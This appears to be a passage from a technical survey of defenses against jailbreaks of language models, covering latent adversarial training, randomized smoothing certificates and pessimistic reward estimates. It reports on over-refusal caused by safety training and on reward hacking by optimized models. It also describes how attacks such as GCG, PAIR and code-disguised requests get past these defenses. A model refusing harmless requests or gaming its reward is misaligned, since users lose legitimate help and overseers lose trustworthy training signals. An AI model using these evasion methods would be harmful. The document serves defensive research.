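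Both methods needed at least 299 times less compute for training than R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds on an A100 chip, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. R2D2 also answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests, while CAT answered 97.5% on the same family of models. R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands, as most of its training requests were. Some of Xhonneux and colleagues' own models had the same problem.

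*MixAT* (2025) reports that training only on continuous changes or only on text attacks limits how well a model generalizes. It combines the two, so training again requires text attacks.

### Do real jailbreaks fall inside the trained region?

Even perfect training would guarantee safety only for activations within ε of those for the training requests. The method can therefore stop unknown jailbreaks only if their activations fall in that region or are similar enough to those in it for the model to generalize. Jailbreaks usually add or replace many words, so their activations don't line up position by position with those of the plain request. This means the guarantee rarely applies to them directly, and experiments are needed to determine whether the training generalizes to them.

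Cancedda and coauthors gave the best argument that training on internal perturbations should protect against unseen attacks, in a 2025 paper on Refusal Feature Adversarial Training (ReFAT). They found that different attacks all suppress the same "refusal feature", a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They also found that removing this feature approximates the internal change that most damages the model's safety. ReFAT therefore removes the feature during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, without having to search for the worst-case perturbation.

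If removing the feature were close enough to the worst case, ReFAT should stop most attacks. In Yi and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B with HarmBench requests, ReFAT cut GCG's success rate from 20.8% to zero and PAIR's from 62.4% to 23.9%, but the random-search attack's rate fell only from 91.8% to 88.1%. Either that attack does something besides removing the feature, or removing an averaged version of the feature in training poorly approximates what the attack does to a particular request.

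Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to withstand optimized attacks can still fail when someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to the training data. The inner search thoroughly covers the neighborhood of each training prompt, but the prompts cover only a small part of the language people use.

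Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a language model that can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They give this model a harmful answer and have it generate 1,000 prompts that might have led to that answer. They then run CAT on the 16 prompts that work best against the model they are defending. Because DAT chooses prompts by how well they work as attacks, it no longer counts as attack-free.

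Hu and colleagues prove that if the generated prompts resemble the real distribution closely enough, their average worst-case loss will be close to the average on the real distribution. If the loss never exceeds M and the average distance between the two distributions is d, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two averages differ by at most 2Md. However, d is unknown for prompts that attackers have not yet written.

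*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption most directly. It measures attacks with StrongREJECT, a judge that scores how harmful and useful each answer is. The table shows the average scores for Qwen2.5-7B on a scale from 0 to 100, not the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Original model | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
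| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Translated requests | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Requests disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 19.4 |

Existing methods carried over fairly well to translation attacks but hardly at all to code attacks, on both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. So the central assumption holds for some kinds of attack and fails badly for at least one. DAT's generated prompts were supposed to fill such gaps, but they did not help with code either.

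### Protecting the worst group

One response to such gaps is to list the kinds of input that matter and make sure that none of them does badly. Distributionally robust optimization, in its common group form, minimizes the loss on whichever group of data is currently worst:

min over θ of max over g = 1, …, m of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D_g [L(θ, x, y)]

Each D_g is the distribution of one group. Suppose 90% of the training requests are in plain English, 5% are translations and 5% are role-play, with losses of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, respectively. The average loss is about 0.28, which looks fine. Group optimization lowers the translation loss until another group has the highest loss, so low losses on common inputs can't mask a high loss on rare ones.

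This objective guards against neglecting known kinds of input, so it doesn't cover requests disguised as code unless someone defines them as a group. LAT searches for failures around each example and needs no group labels, but the region it searches may leave out a group.

### Simulating jailbroken activations

A newer approach is meant to generate a wide variety of internal failures without listing them. It builds on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post that describes a way to explore what a model can do. The post's method adds a vector to an early layer and adjusts the vector to change later activations as much as possible. Some of the resulting vectors override a model's safety training, although the search doesn't target that effect.

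*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, turns this into a defense. The inner step simulates jailbreaks by starting from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses and finding varied directions that lead away from refusal. The outer step trains a small add-on that pushes the shifted activations back toward refusal and leaves those of harmless requests alone. The add-on works while the model runs and doesn't change the model's weights.

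The builders used no jailbreaks, so all six jailbreak families in the tests were unseen. Across three models, the paper reports attack success rates mostly below 5%. According to the machine-written summary in Paper Notes' *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), these figures are StrongREJECT scores, and the average for Llama 3 8B was 4.0, compared with 5.1 for LAT. The summary also reports that on Mistral 7B, GCG scored 63.3 against the original model and 7.1 against the defended one. In an adaptive test, where the attack also tried to weaken the add-on's push toward refusal, the score rose to 15.5. The rise is modest, but the authors ran the test themselves, and authors have a poor record of breaking their own defenses.

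Chen and colleagues brought the idea back to training the model itself. They argue that targeted LAT covers too few kinds of failure because it always pushes the model toward a fixed harmful answer, while real jailbreaks can also draw out role-play, code or answers in other languages. Their inner step optimizes many directions at once. For each direction k, they compute c_k, the average change it causes at a deeper layer across a batch of harmful requests. They then maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K].

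This rewards changes that are both large and different from one another. If two directions each cause a change of length 3, the nuclear norm is about 4.2 when the changes are identical and 6 when they are at right angles. Because the changes are averaged over requests, a direction's effects mostly cancel out if they are opposite on different requests.

The StrongREJECT score for requests disguised as code fell from between 22 and 26 to 6.3 on Qwen2.5-7B, 8.3 on Llama 3 8B and 8.9 on Mistral 7B. On Qwen, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512, and both worked better than training on a single targeted direction. Variety therefore seems to explain the improvement better than the amount of perturbation does. The attacks were all standard, though, and an attacker who knew about this training could look for a kind of failure that the directions don't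 cover.

### Over-refusal and LATPC

Nearly all of these methods make models refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal with OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Original model | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DAT | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 38.4% | 29.9% | 27.4% | 19.5% |
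| Mistral 7B | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 4.2% |

Their own method does best on two of the three models, but still roughly doubles over-refusal on both. They also trained on 1,000 other prompts from OR-Bench, which probably helped. The rates depend heavily on the test. Yi and colleagues used 130 OR-Bench prompts and a different judge, and found that the original Mistral 7B already refused 22.5% of them.

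Yi and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' activations. Before adversarial training, the activations for harmless but suspicious-looking prompts were close to those for ordinary harmless prompts. After training, they had moved part of the way toward those for harmful prompts. LATPC (latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration) is meant to move them back.

The training stage resembles ReFAT. It takes the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests and keeps only the components most consistent across examples. It then subtracts these components from the activations of harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. The calibration stage runs when the model is in use. A simple classifier at each layer checks whether a prompt resembles those that seem suspicious but are harmless. If it does, the system shifts the activations just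 far enough that the classifier labels the prompt ordinary.

| Model | Original over-refusal | After training, no calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Calibration removed much of the added over-refusal, but all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as before. The paper's main comparison gives a lower over-refusal rate for LATPC on Llama 3, 26.2%, compared with 44.6% for targeted LAT.

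Calibration had mixed effects on security. It lowered the random-search attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is surprising because calibration is meant to reduce refusals. On Mistral, the rate rose from 10.7% to 26.4%. This increase is easier to explain. Yi and colleagues trained the classifiers only on harmless prompts, some suspicious-looking and some ordinary, so the classifiers may mistake a truly harmful request for a suspicious-looking harmless one and shift it toward compliance. An attacker who knew this could try to trigger the shift on purpose, but none of the attacks in the paper was designed to do that.

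## Randomized smoothing and its guarantees

Randomized smoothing runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote among the results. An attack that depends on the input's exact details should fail on most of the copies and so lose the vote. Smoothing can come with a certificate, which covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet if they stay within its limits. Worst-case training rarely offers a guarantee against real jailbreaks.

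### Voting on noisy pictures

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for image classifiers. They add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the picture, and the most common label wins. No change to the picture smaller than R can alter the winner:

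R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- p_A is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28.
- R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

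With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by almost two-thirds of its full range, or 1,000 pixels by about 2% each.

The proof works because changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies given each label can't change much. With two possible labels, the winner's share falls at worst from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the winner's share from 90% to 61%, which is still a majority. The worst-case share reaches 50% at a size of 0.64.

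The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or about how the attacker finds the change, so it holds against an adaptive attacker who has the weights. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A and p_B alone can't guarantee a larger radius, because some classifier with the same probabilities would fail just outside R.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. This took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, and left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Labeling a picture without certifying a radius took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. They trained the classifier on noisy pictures so that it could recognize them, but used no adversarial examples.

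The paper's best classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labeled and certified 49% of the photos. The best classifier for a radius of 3 did so for 12%. More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered photos was 67% for the first classifier and 44% for the second.

### Carrying the idea over to text

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text because text is made of discrete characters or tokens. The noise has to replace, insert, delete or hide whole characters or tokens, and a few such changes can make a request unreadable. Chatbots also write free text instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels, so the system has to take votes on something else, such as whether each answer is a refusal.

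Attackers writing a jailbreak also have no reason to keep their changes small. An altered picture may need to look normal to a person, but a jailbreak only has to work on the model, and the text it adds can be longer than the request itself.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, introduced the best-known version for language models. It needs no retraining and works with any model that accepts text:

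1. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. It alters q% of the characters in each copy. It can replace characters at random positions (a swap), replace a continuous block (a patch), or insert new ones.
3. The model answers every copy, and a judge marks each answer as jailbroken or safe.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbroken, the user gets one of those, and otherwise one of the safe ones. A tie therefore counts as safe.

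The defense deliberately returns some answers that its judge marks as jailbroken. The simplest judge only looks for refusal phrases, so it also marks normal answers to harmless requests as jailbroken, and users should receive those answers.

If each copy is safe with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t)

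This is the chance of getting at least N/2 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. With 10 copies, five safe answers are enough. If α is 0.8, the defense holds 99.4% of the time. If α is 0.4, it holds only 36.7% of the time, worse than the 40% for a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whatever usually happens to one copy, so the guarantee depends on α being high.

Robey and colleagues calculate α for attacks that add a string of text, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. They assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. They can then work out how often random noise will change at least k of those characters.

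The value of k matters a lot. In the experiments on Llama 2, the average attacked prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Swapping 5% of the characters replaces eight, and on average between four and five of those are in the suffix. The table shows this case under the paper's assumptions, with an alphabet of 100 characters.

| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | Chance that one copy is safe | Chance that a vote of 10 is safe |
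|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% |
| 8 | 0.8% | Almost 0% |

More noise would help against sturdier attacks, but it would also damage ordinary requests. The developer also can't know k for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

### SmoothLLM against gibberish and plain language

Optimized suffixes were very fragile. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model from 2023, and on 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM, using swaps and more than six copies, reduced both rates to below 1%.

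Robey and colleagues also compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability. This comparison used 10 copies and 5% noise. The rates are the shares of harmful requests in the jailbreak benchmark JBB-Behaviors for which the attack worked.

| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
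| | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

SmoothLLM's results against GCG are less impressive because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and a much simpler filter stops them just as well. PAIR's plain-language requests usually keep their meaning after a few typos. SmoothLLM did help against PAIR, but the attack still worked for about half of the requests on Vicuna and a quarter on GPT-4.

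The noise also made the models less useful. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 62.1% with 10 copies and 5% swaps, and to 67.0% with patches. Heavier noise can also cause the judge to misclassify replies. At 20% noise, the model often replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal phrase.

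In their adaptive test, Robey and colleagues tried to optimize GCG suffixes against SmoothLLM itself. GCG needs a gradient, but SmoothLLM has none because of its random edits and its vote. So they built a substitute that alters tokens instead of characters, optimized suffixes against it, and tried them on SmoothLLM. These suffixes worked no better than ordinary GCG suffixes.

This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks, since the attack may have failed mainly because of the substitute rather than the defense. Several of the ICLR 2018 image defenses also looked strong only because they had no usable gradient. An attacker can also work without gradients, as PAIR does.

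### Replacing the fragility assumption with a measured one

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really are k-unstable. They generated GCG and PAIR attacks for 500 harmful requests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and then changed more and more characters. The success rate did not drop to zero at any particular k. It fell quickly at first and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted the curve

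attack success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

where k is now the number of changed characters. The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks would still work after any number of changes.

They replace Robey and colleagues' assumption with a looser one, "(k, ε)-unstable", under which an attack still works after k or more changes with a probability of at most ε. In their example, an organization wants SmoothLLM to hold at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, each copy then has at least a 93% chance of being safe, and a vote of 10 copies easily meets the target.

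The result is very different with patches, where the fitted curve levels off at 4.3% and falls below 5% only after 28 changes. But 10% noise changes only 24 characters in this prompt, so the certificate no longer applies at a 5% tolerance. PAIR's success rate also fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off higher. If the curve levels off above ε, no value of k is large enough.

The new assumption is more realistic, but it removes much of a certificate's appeal. Kumarappan and Mehrotra have to fit the curve separately for every combination of model, attack and type of noise, so the developer needs examples of the attack. They also assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the noise. An attacker who optimized a suffix to survive typos would produce a different curve.

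Another problem is that the certificate requires ε to hold for each individual attack, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success rates across many attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks survive any amount of noise and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is 5%, so the binomial formula predicts that a vote of 10 copies will almost never fail. But the 5% of attacks that survive noise would win every vote, however many copies the system used.

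### Certifying a number of edits

Erase-and-check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), needs no assumption about fragility. It starts with a filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. An attacker might fool the filter by adding tokens to a harmful request, so erase-and-check generates every shortened prompt that could be the original request, assuming the attacker added at most d tokens, and runs the filter on each one. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags it or any shortened version as harmful.

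Suppose an attacker adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request, and d is 20. The system removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20. With five tokens removed, only the original request is left. If the filter recognizes that request as harmful, the attack fails, whichever five tokens the attacker chose.

The certificate is therefore the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without any attack, so the researchers could calculate it without using jailbreaks. Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, detected all 120 test requests.

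The 100% probably wouldn't hold for harmful requests in general. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 400 requests from AdvBench and tested it on the remaining 120. Robey and colleagues point out that AdvBench is repetitive, with 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in nearly the same words.

Erase-and-check gets a stronger guarantee than a majority vote because it blocks a prompt if the filter flags even one version. If a majority had to be flagged, the certificate could cover suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, however good the filter was. The drawback is that a single mistake by the filter blocks a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system still let 97% of harmless prompts through.

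The running time depends on where the attacker may add tokens.

- If the tokens all come at the end, the system checks the prompt and d shortened versions.
- If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions grows roughly with the prompt's length times d. DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt with d = 30.
- If they can be scattered, the system has to try every combination of up to d tokens. DistilBERT took 0.32 seconds with d = 2, 4.59 seconds with d = 4 and 28.11 seconds with d = 6.

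Those times are for harmless prompts that averaged about 14 tokens. Removing up to six scattered tokens from a 14-token prompt gives 6,476 versions to check, including the original. For a 100-token prompt, the number is about 1.27 billion.

Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions in the suffix case. This caught over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter in under 0.03 seconds per prompt, but the certificate no longer holds, because the sample may miss the version with exactly the adversarial suffix removed.

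Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to voting, but hide random tokens instead of replacing characters. Each copy keeps k of the user's n tokens, and the system's own instructions stay visible. The researchers train the model to judge requests from these fragments. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the probability that a copy shows none of them is

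P₀ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

The attack can't affect those copies. In the worst case, it changes the vote of every other copy, moving a share of 1 − P₀ from the winner to the runner-up. The result is therefore guaranteed only if p_A − p_B > 2(1 − P₀). With 40 tokens, 10 of them visible, and a vote of 95% to 5%, the guarantee holds when two tokens are replaced.

The paper's condition, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2P₀, is too lenient. Suppose 60% of copies lead to a refusal and the attacker replaces one of the 40 tokens. That token is visible in a quarter of the copies, so refusals could fall to 35%, yet the condition would still certify the refusal. The paper's certified radii depend on this condition. The abstract also reports that the method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that result was measured and doesn't depend on the certificate.

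### Disrupting a prompt and then repairing it

Smoothing with typos has two weaknesses. It hardly changes the meaning of a plain-language jailbreak, and it makes harmless requests harder to read. SemanticSmooth, a 2024 defense, rewords each copy instead, for example by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by damaging characters or words in each copy and then rewriting the copy into normal text. If most answers to the rewritten copies are not refusals, the model answers the original prompt. Otherwise the user gets one of the refusals.

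The guarantee in the title applies to any defense that votes in this way. To keep the chance of a wrong vote below ε, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

where α is again the chance that one copy is safe. For 10 copies and ε = 0.05, α has to be at least 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the binomial formula shows that 0.70 is already enough when a tie counts as safe.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that α is high for any particular attack. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises by at least a fixed amount L with each unit of noise. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and their argument needs a minimum. In effect, they assume that attacks are fragile, much as Robey and colleagues do.

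Their experiments are more informative because they retest the earlier defenses under the same conditions. SemanticSmooth and the new method each have two versions, one that picks the rewriting operation at random and one that uses a small neural network to pick it. The attack columns show success rates on AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-7B, and the last column shows accuracy on harmless instructions with requirements such as writing only in lowercase. For the adaptive test, PAIR ran directly against the defended model. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies.

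| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 28% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth, random | 7.4% | 26% | 26% | 52% | 42.5% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned | 2.4% | 14% | 16% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify, random | 3.1% | 20% | 24% | 52% | 52.4% |
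| Disrupt-and-rectify, learned | 1.0% | 10% | 12% | 38% | 58.0% |

Repairing the text helps with harmless requests. The new method lowers accuracy on them by 4 to 9 percentage points, compared with 30 for SmoothLLM. Erase-and-check resisted the attacks well but did badly on harmless instructions. It had let nearly all harmless prompts through in Kumar and colleagues' tests, but those prompts were short, simple questions written by ChatGPT, so they were probably a much easier test.

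Much of the learned version's advantage comes from attack examples. Lin and colleagues train its neural network on jailbreak prompts and reward it for blocking them, so it is an attack-trained defense. The random version is not trained on jailbreaks, and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it 52% of the time, compared with 60% against the undefended model. SmoothLLM and the random version of SemanticSmooth did about equally badly.

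The disrupt-and-rectify method did somewhat worse under adaptive attack. Adapting PAIR to the defense raised its success rate on GPT-3.5 from 12% to 16% against the learned version and from 22% to 30% against the random one. These increases are small, but PAIR was the only adaptive attack tested. AutoDAN-Turbo did far better without adapting, succeeding 31% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 38% on Qwen against the learned version. The adaptive results are therefore a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

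The method is also slow. Processing a prompt with 10 copies took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7. Using two copies took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's success rate at 1% or below on Llama 2.

### Edits and meanings

Defenses for text offer two kinds of guarantees. Erase-and-check and token hiding cover every attack up to a stated number of edits. SmoothLLM and disrupt-and-rectify cover attacks of any design, but only if noise reliably breaks them, which developers can check only for attacks they already have.

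Neither kind of guarantee covers every rewording of a request. If someone translates a harmful request or turns it into a story, erase-and-check can't recover the original by deleting parts of the prompt, and adding a few typos won't remove the harmful meaning. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

Certifying more edits wouldn't solve this. Requests in AdvBench average about 16 tokens. A certificate against 16 replaced tokens would cover every rewording of the same length, but also every harmless 16-token prompt, so the system would have to refuse those too. The number of replaced words doesn't determine whether a request stays dangerous, since replacing one word can make it harmless and a faithful translation may replace every word without changing what it asks for.

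## Pessimistic value estimates

Pessimistic methods mostly defend against a training algorithm, not against a person writing prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores answers, but its scores only approximate what people want. If it overrates some kind of bad answer, training will push the language model toward that kind of answer, much as GCG adjusts a string of text to break a model.

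Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. Typically the answers improve for a while and then get worse by people's standards, even though the reward model's scores keep rising. Developers can't list the reward model's errors in advance, just as they can't list unseen jailbreaks.

Pessimism means giving a low score to any option whose value is uncertain. The two usual rules are:

pessimistic score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

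pessimistic score = lowest score from any model in an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task, and λ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Neither rule requires examples of exploits.

### Learning from a fixed record

The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. Suppose a driving program learns from recordings of careful drivers. It has no data on driving along the sidewalk, so it could greatly overestimate how well that would go. A program that always picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick actions it has overestimated, and it can't correct those estimates by trying the actions.

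*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a well-known remedy. A Q-value is the total future reward a program expects after taking a certain action in a certain situation. Conservative Q-learning lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data and raises those of actions in the data. Under mild conditions, the resulting estimates are no higher than the true values, on average over the actions the program would choose. The program may miss a good action, but an inflated estimate is much less likely to make it choose a terrible one.

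The drawback is that the program stays close to its data even when the data are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that conservative Q-learning did worse on two simulated movement tasks as the share of random behavior in the data rose.

### Three reward models and two exploits

In this invented example, three reward models score a normal answer and two exploits. The last column subtracts half the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ.

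| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Exploit that fools two models | 9, 9, 1 | 6.3 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 8.6 |

The mean ranks the first exploit above the normal answer, while both pessimistic rules rank it below. All three rules rank the second exploit above the normal answer. Pessimism depends on the models disagreeing, so it can't help when they share a flaw.

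Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are closely related. They start from the formula

pessimistic score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is each model's score. The formula describes a small game. An imaginary opponent shifts weight toward the models with the lowest scores and pays a price for doing so, which β sets. If β is very large, the opponent can't afford to shift anything, and the result is the mean. If β is close to zero, the result is the minimum. With β = 1, the first exploit gets 2.1 and the normal answer 5.5.

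Subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the mean score gives the same result as the formula if the scores follow a bell curve. The scores 9, 9 and 1 don't, which is why the table shows −0.8, lower than any of the three models' scores. Variance is also hard to estimate from a few models, and Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% with five. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it explains what each rule assumes but not which works best.

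### Ensembles in 2023

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic experiments on language models. Asking people to rate huge numbers of answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters rated them instead. The researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences. In some runs they flipped 25% of those preferences to imitate disagreement between human raters.

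They tested two ways of optimizing against the ensemble. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers, up to 12,500 in their tests, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The second was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model's weights.

- With best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with flipped ones, compared with single reward models. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimization in both cases. The mean did not when preferences were flipped.
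- With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimization but didn't stop it. Stopping it also took a small KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's answers drift away from those of the original model. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and this noticeably hurt performance.

These tests are adaptive in a way that many jailbreak tests are not, because the optimizer works directly against the defended score.

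In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from real people and reached a less favorable conclusion. They trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

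This diversity helped in a test on summarizing Reddit posts, where a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those from the language model before optimization. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 90% for one whose members also differed in initial training.

All of these ensembles took the mean, which was usually the best rule or close to it. The minimum did worse overall than the other rules. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out independent errors rather than from pessimism. The pessimistic rules did slightly better on this task when the reward models were smaller. That fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were also small and who found that pessimism helped most when the preferences were noisy.

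Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that no ensemble stopped:

- Models trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, compared with roughly 50% after training.
- Models trained to summarize well wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the original text.
- Models trained to be factually accurate wrote very short summaries and left out numbers.

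Every member of the ensemble gave these answers high scores, like the three models that gave 9, 9 and 8. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way. An optimizer is likely to end up in those regions.

### Measuring uncertainty with one model

Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that they need too many computing resources for large training runs and proposes estimating uncertainty with a single model instead.

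In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) base the uncertainty penalty on how unfamiliar an answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so they use its error as the penalty. Training the network requires no examples of exploits or human ratings.

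The researchers tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, with up to 512 answers per question. Each cell shows the best accuracy reached with any number of answers, then the accuracy with 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
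| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty clearly reduced over-optimization, even on the two tests whose questions the network had never trained on. But on those tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar answer. This is a good fallback when the reward model is unreliable, but it works only if good answers look familiar and exploits don't. In one of the paper's examples, the exploit was a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format. An exploit in the usual format would be harder to detect this way.

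*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) builds pessimism into the reward model itself. Its method, PET, repeatedly picks the answer that the current reward model scores highest out of 64. It then trains the reward model to score those answers lower while still matching the human preferences in the data. Matching those preferences limits the pessimism, because the reward model can't mark down answers that the data show people like. PET is partly a form of adversarial training, in which best-of-n sampling supplies the adversarial answers.

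The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

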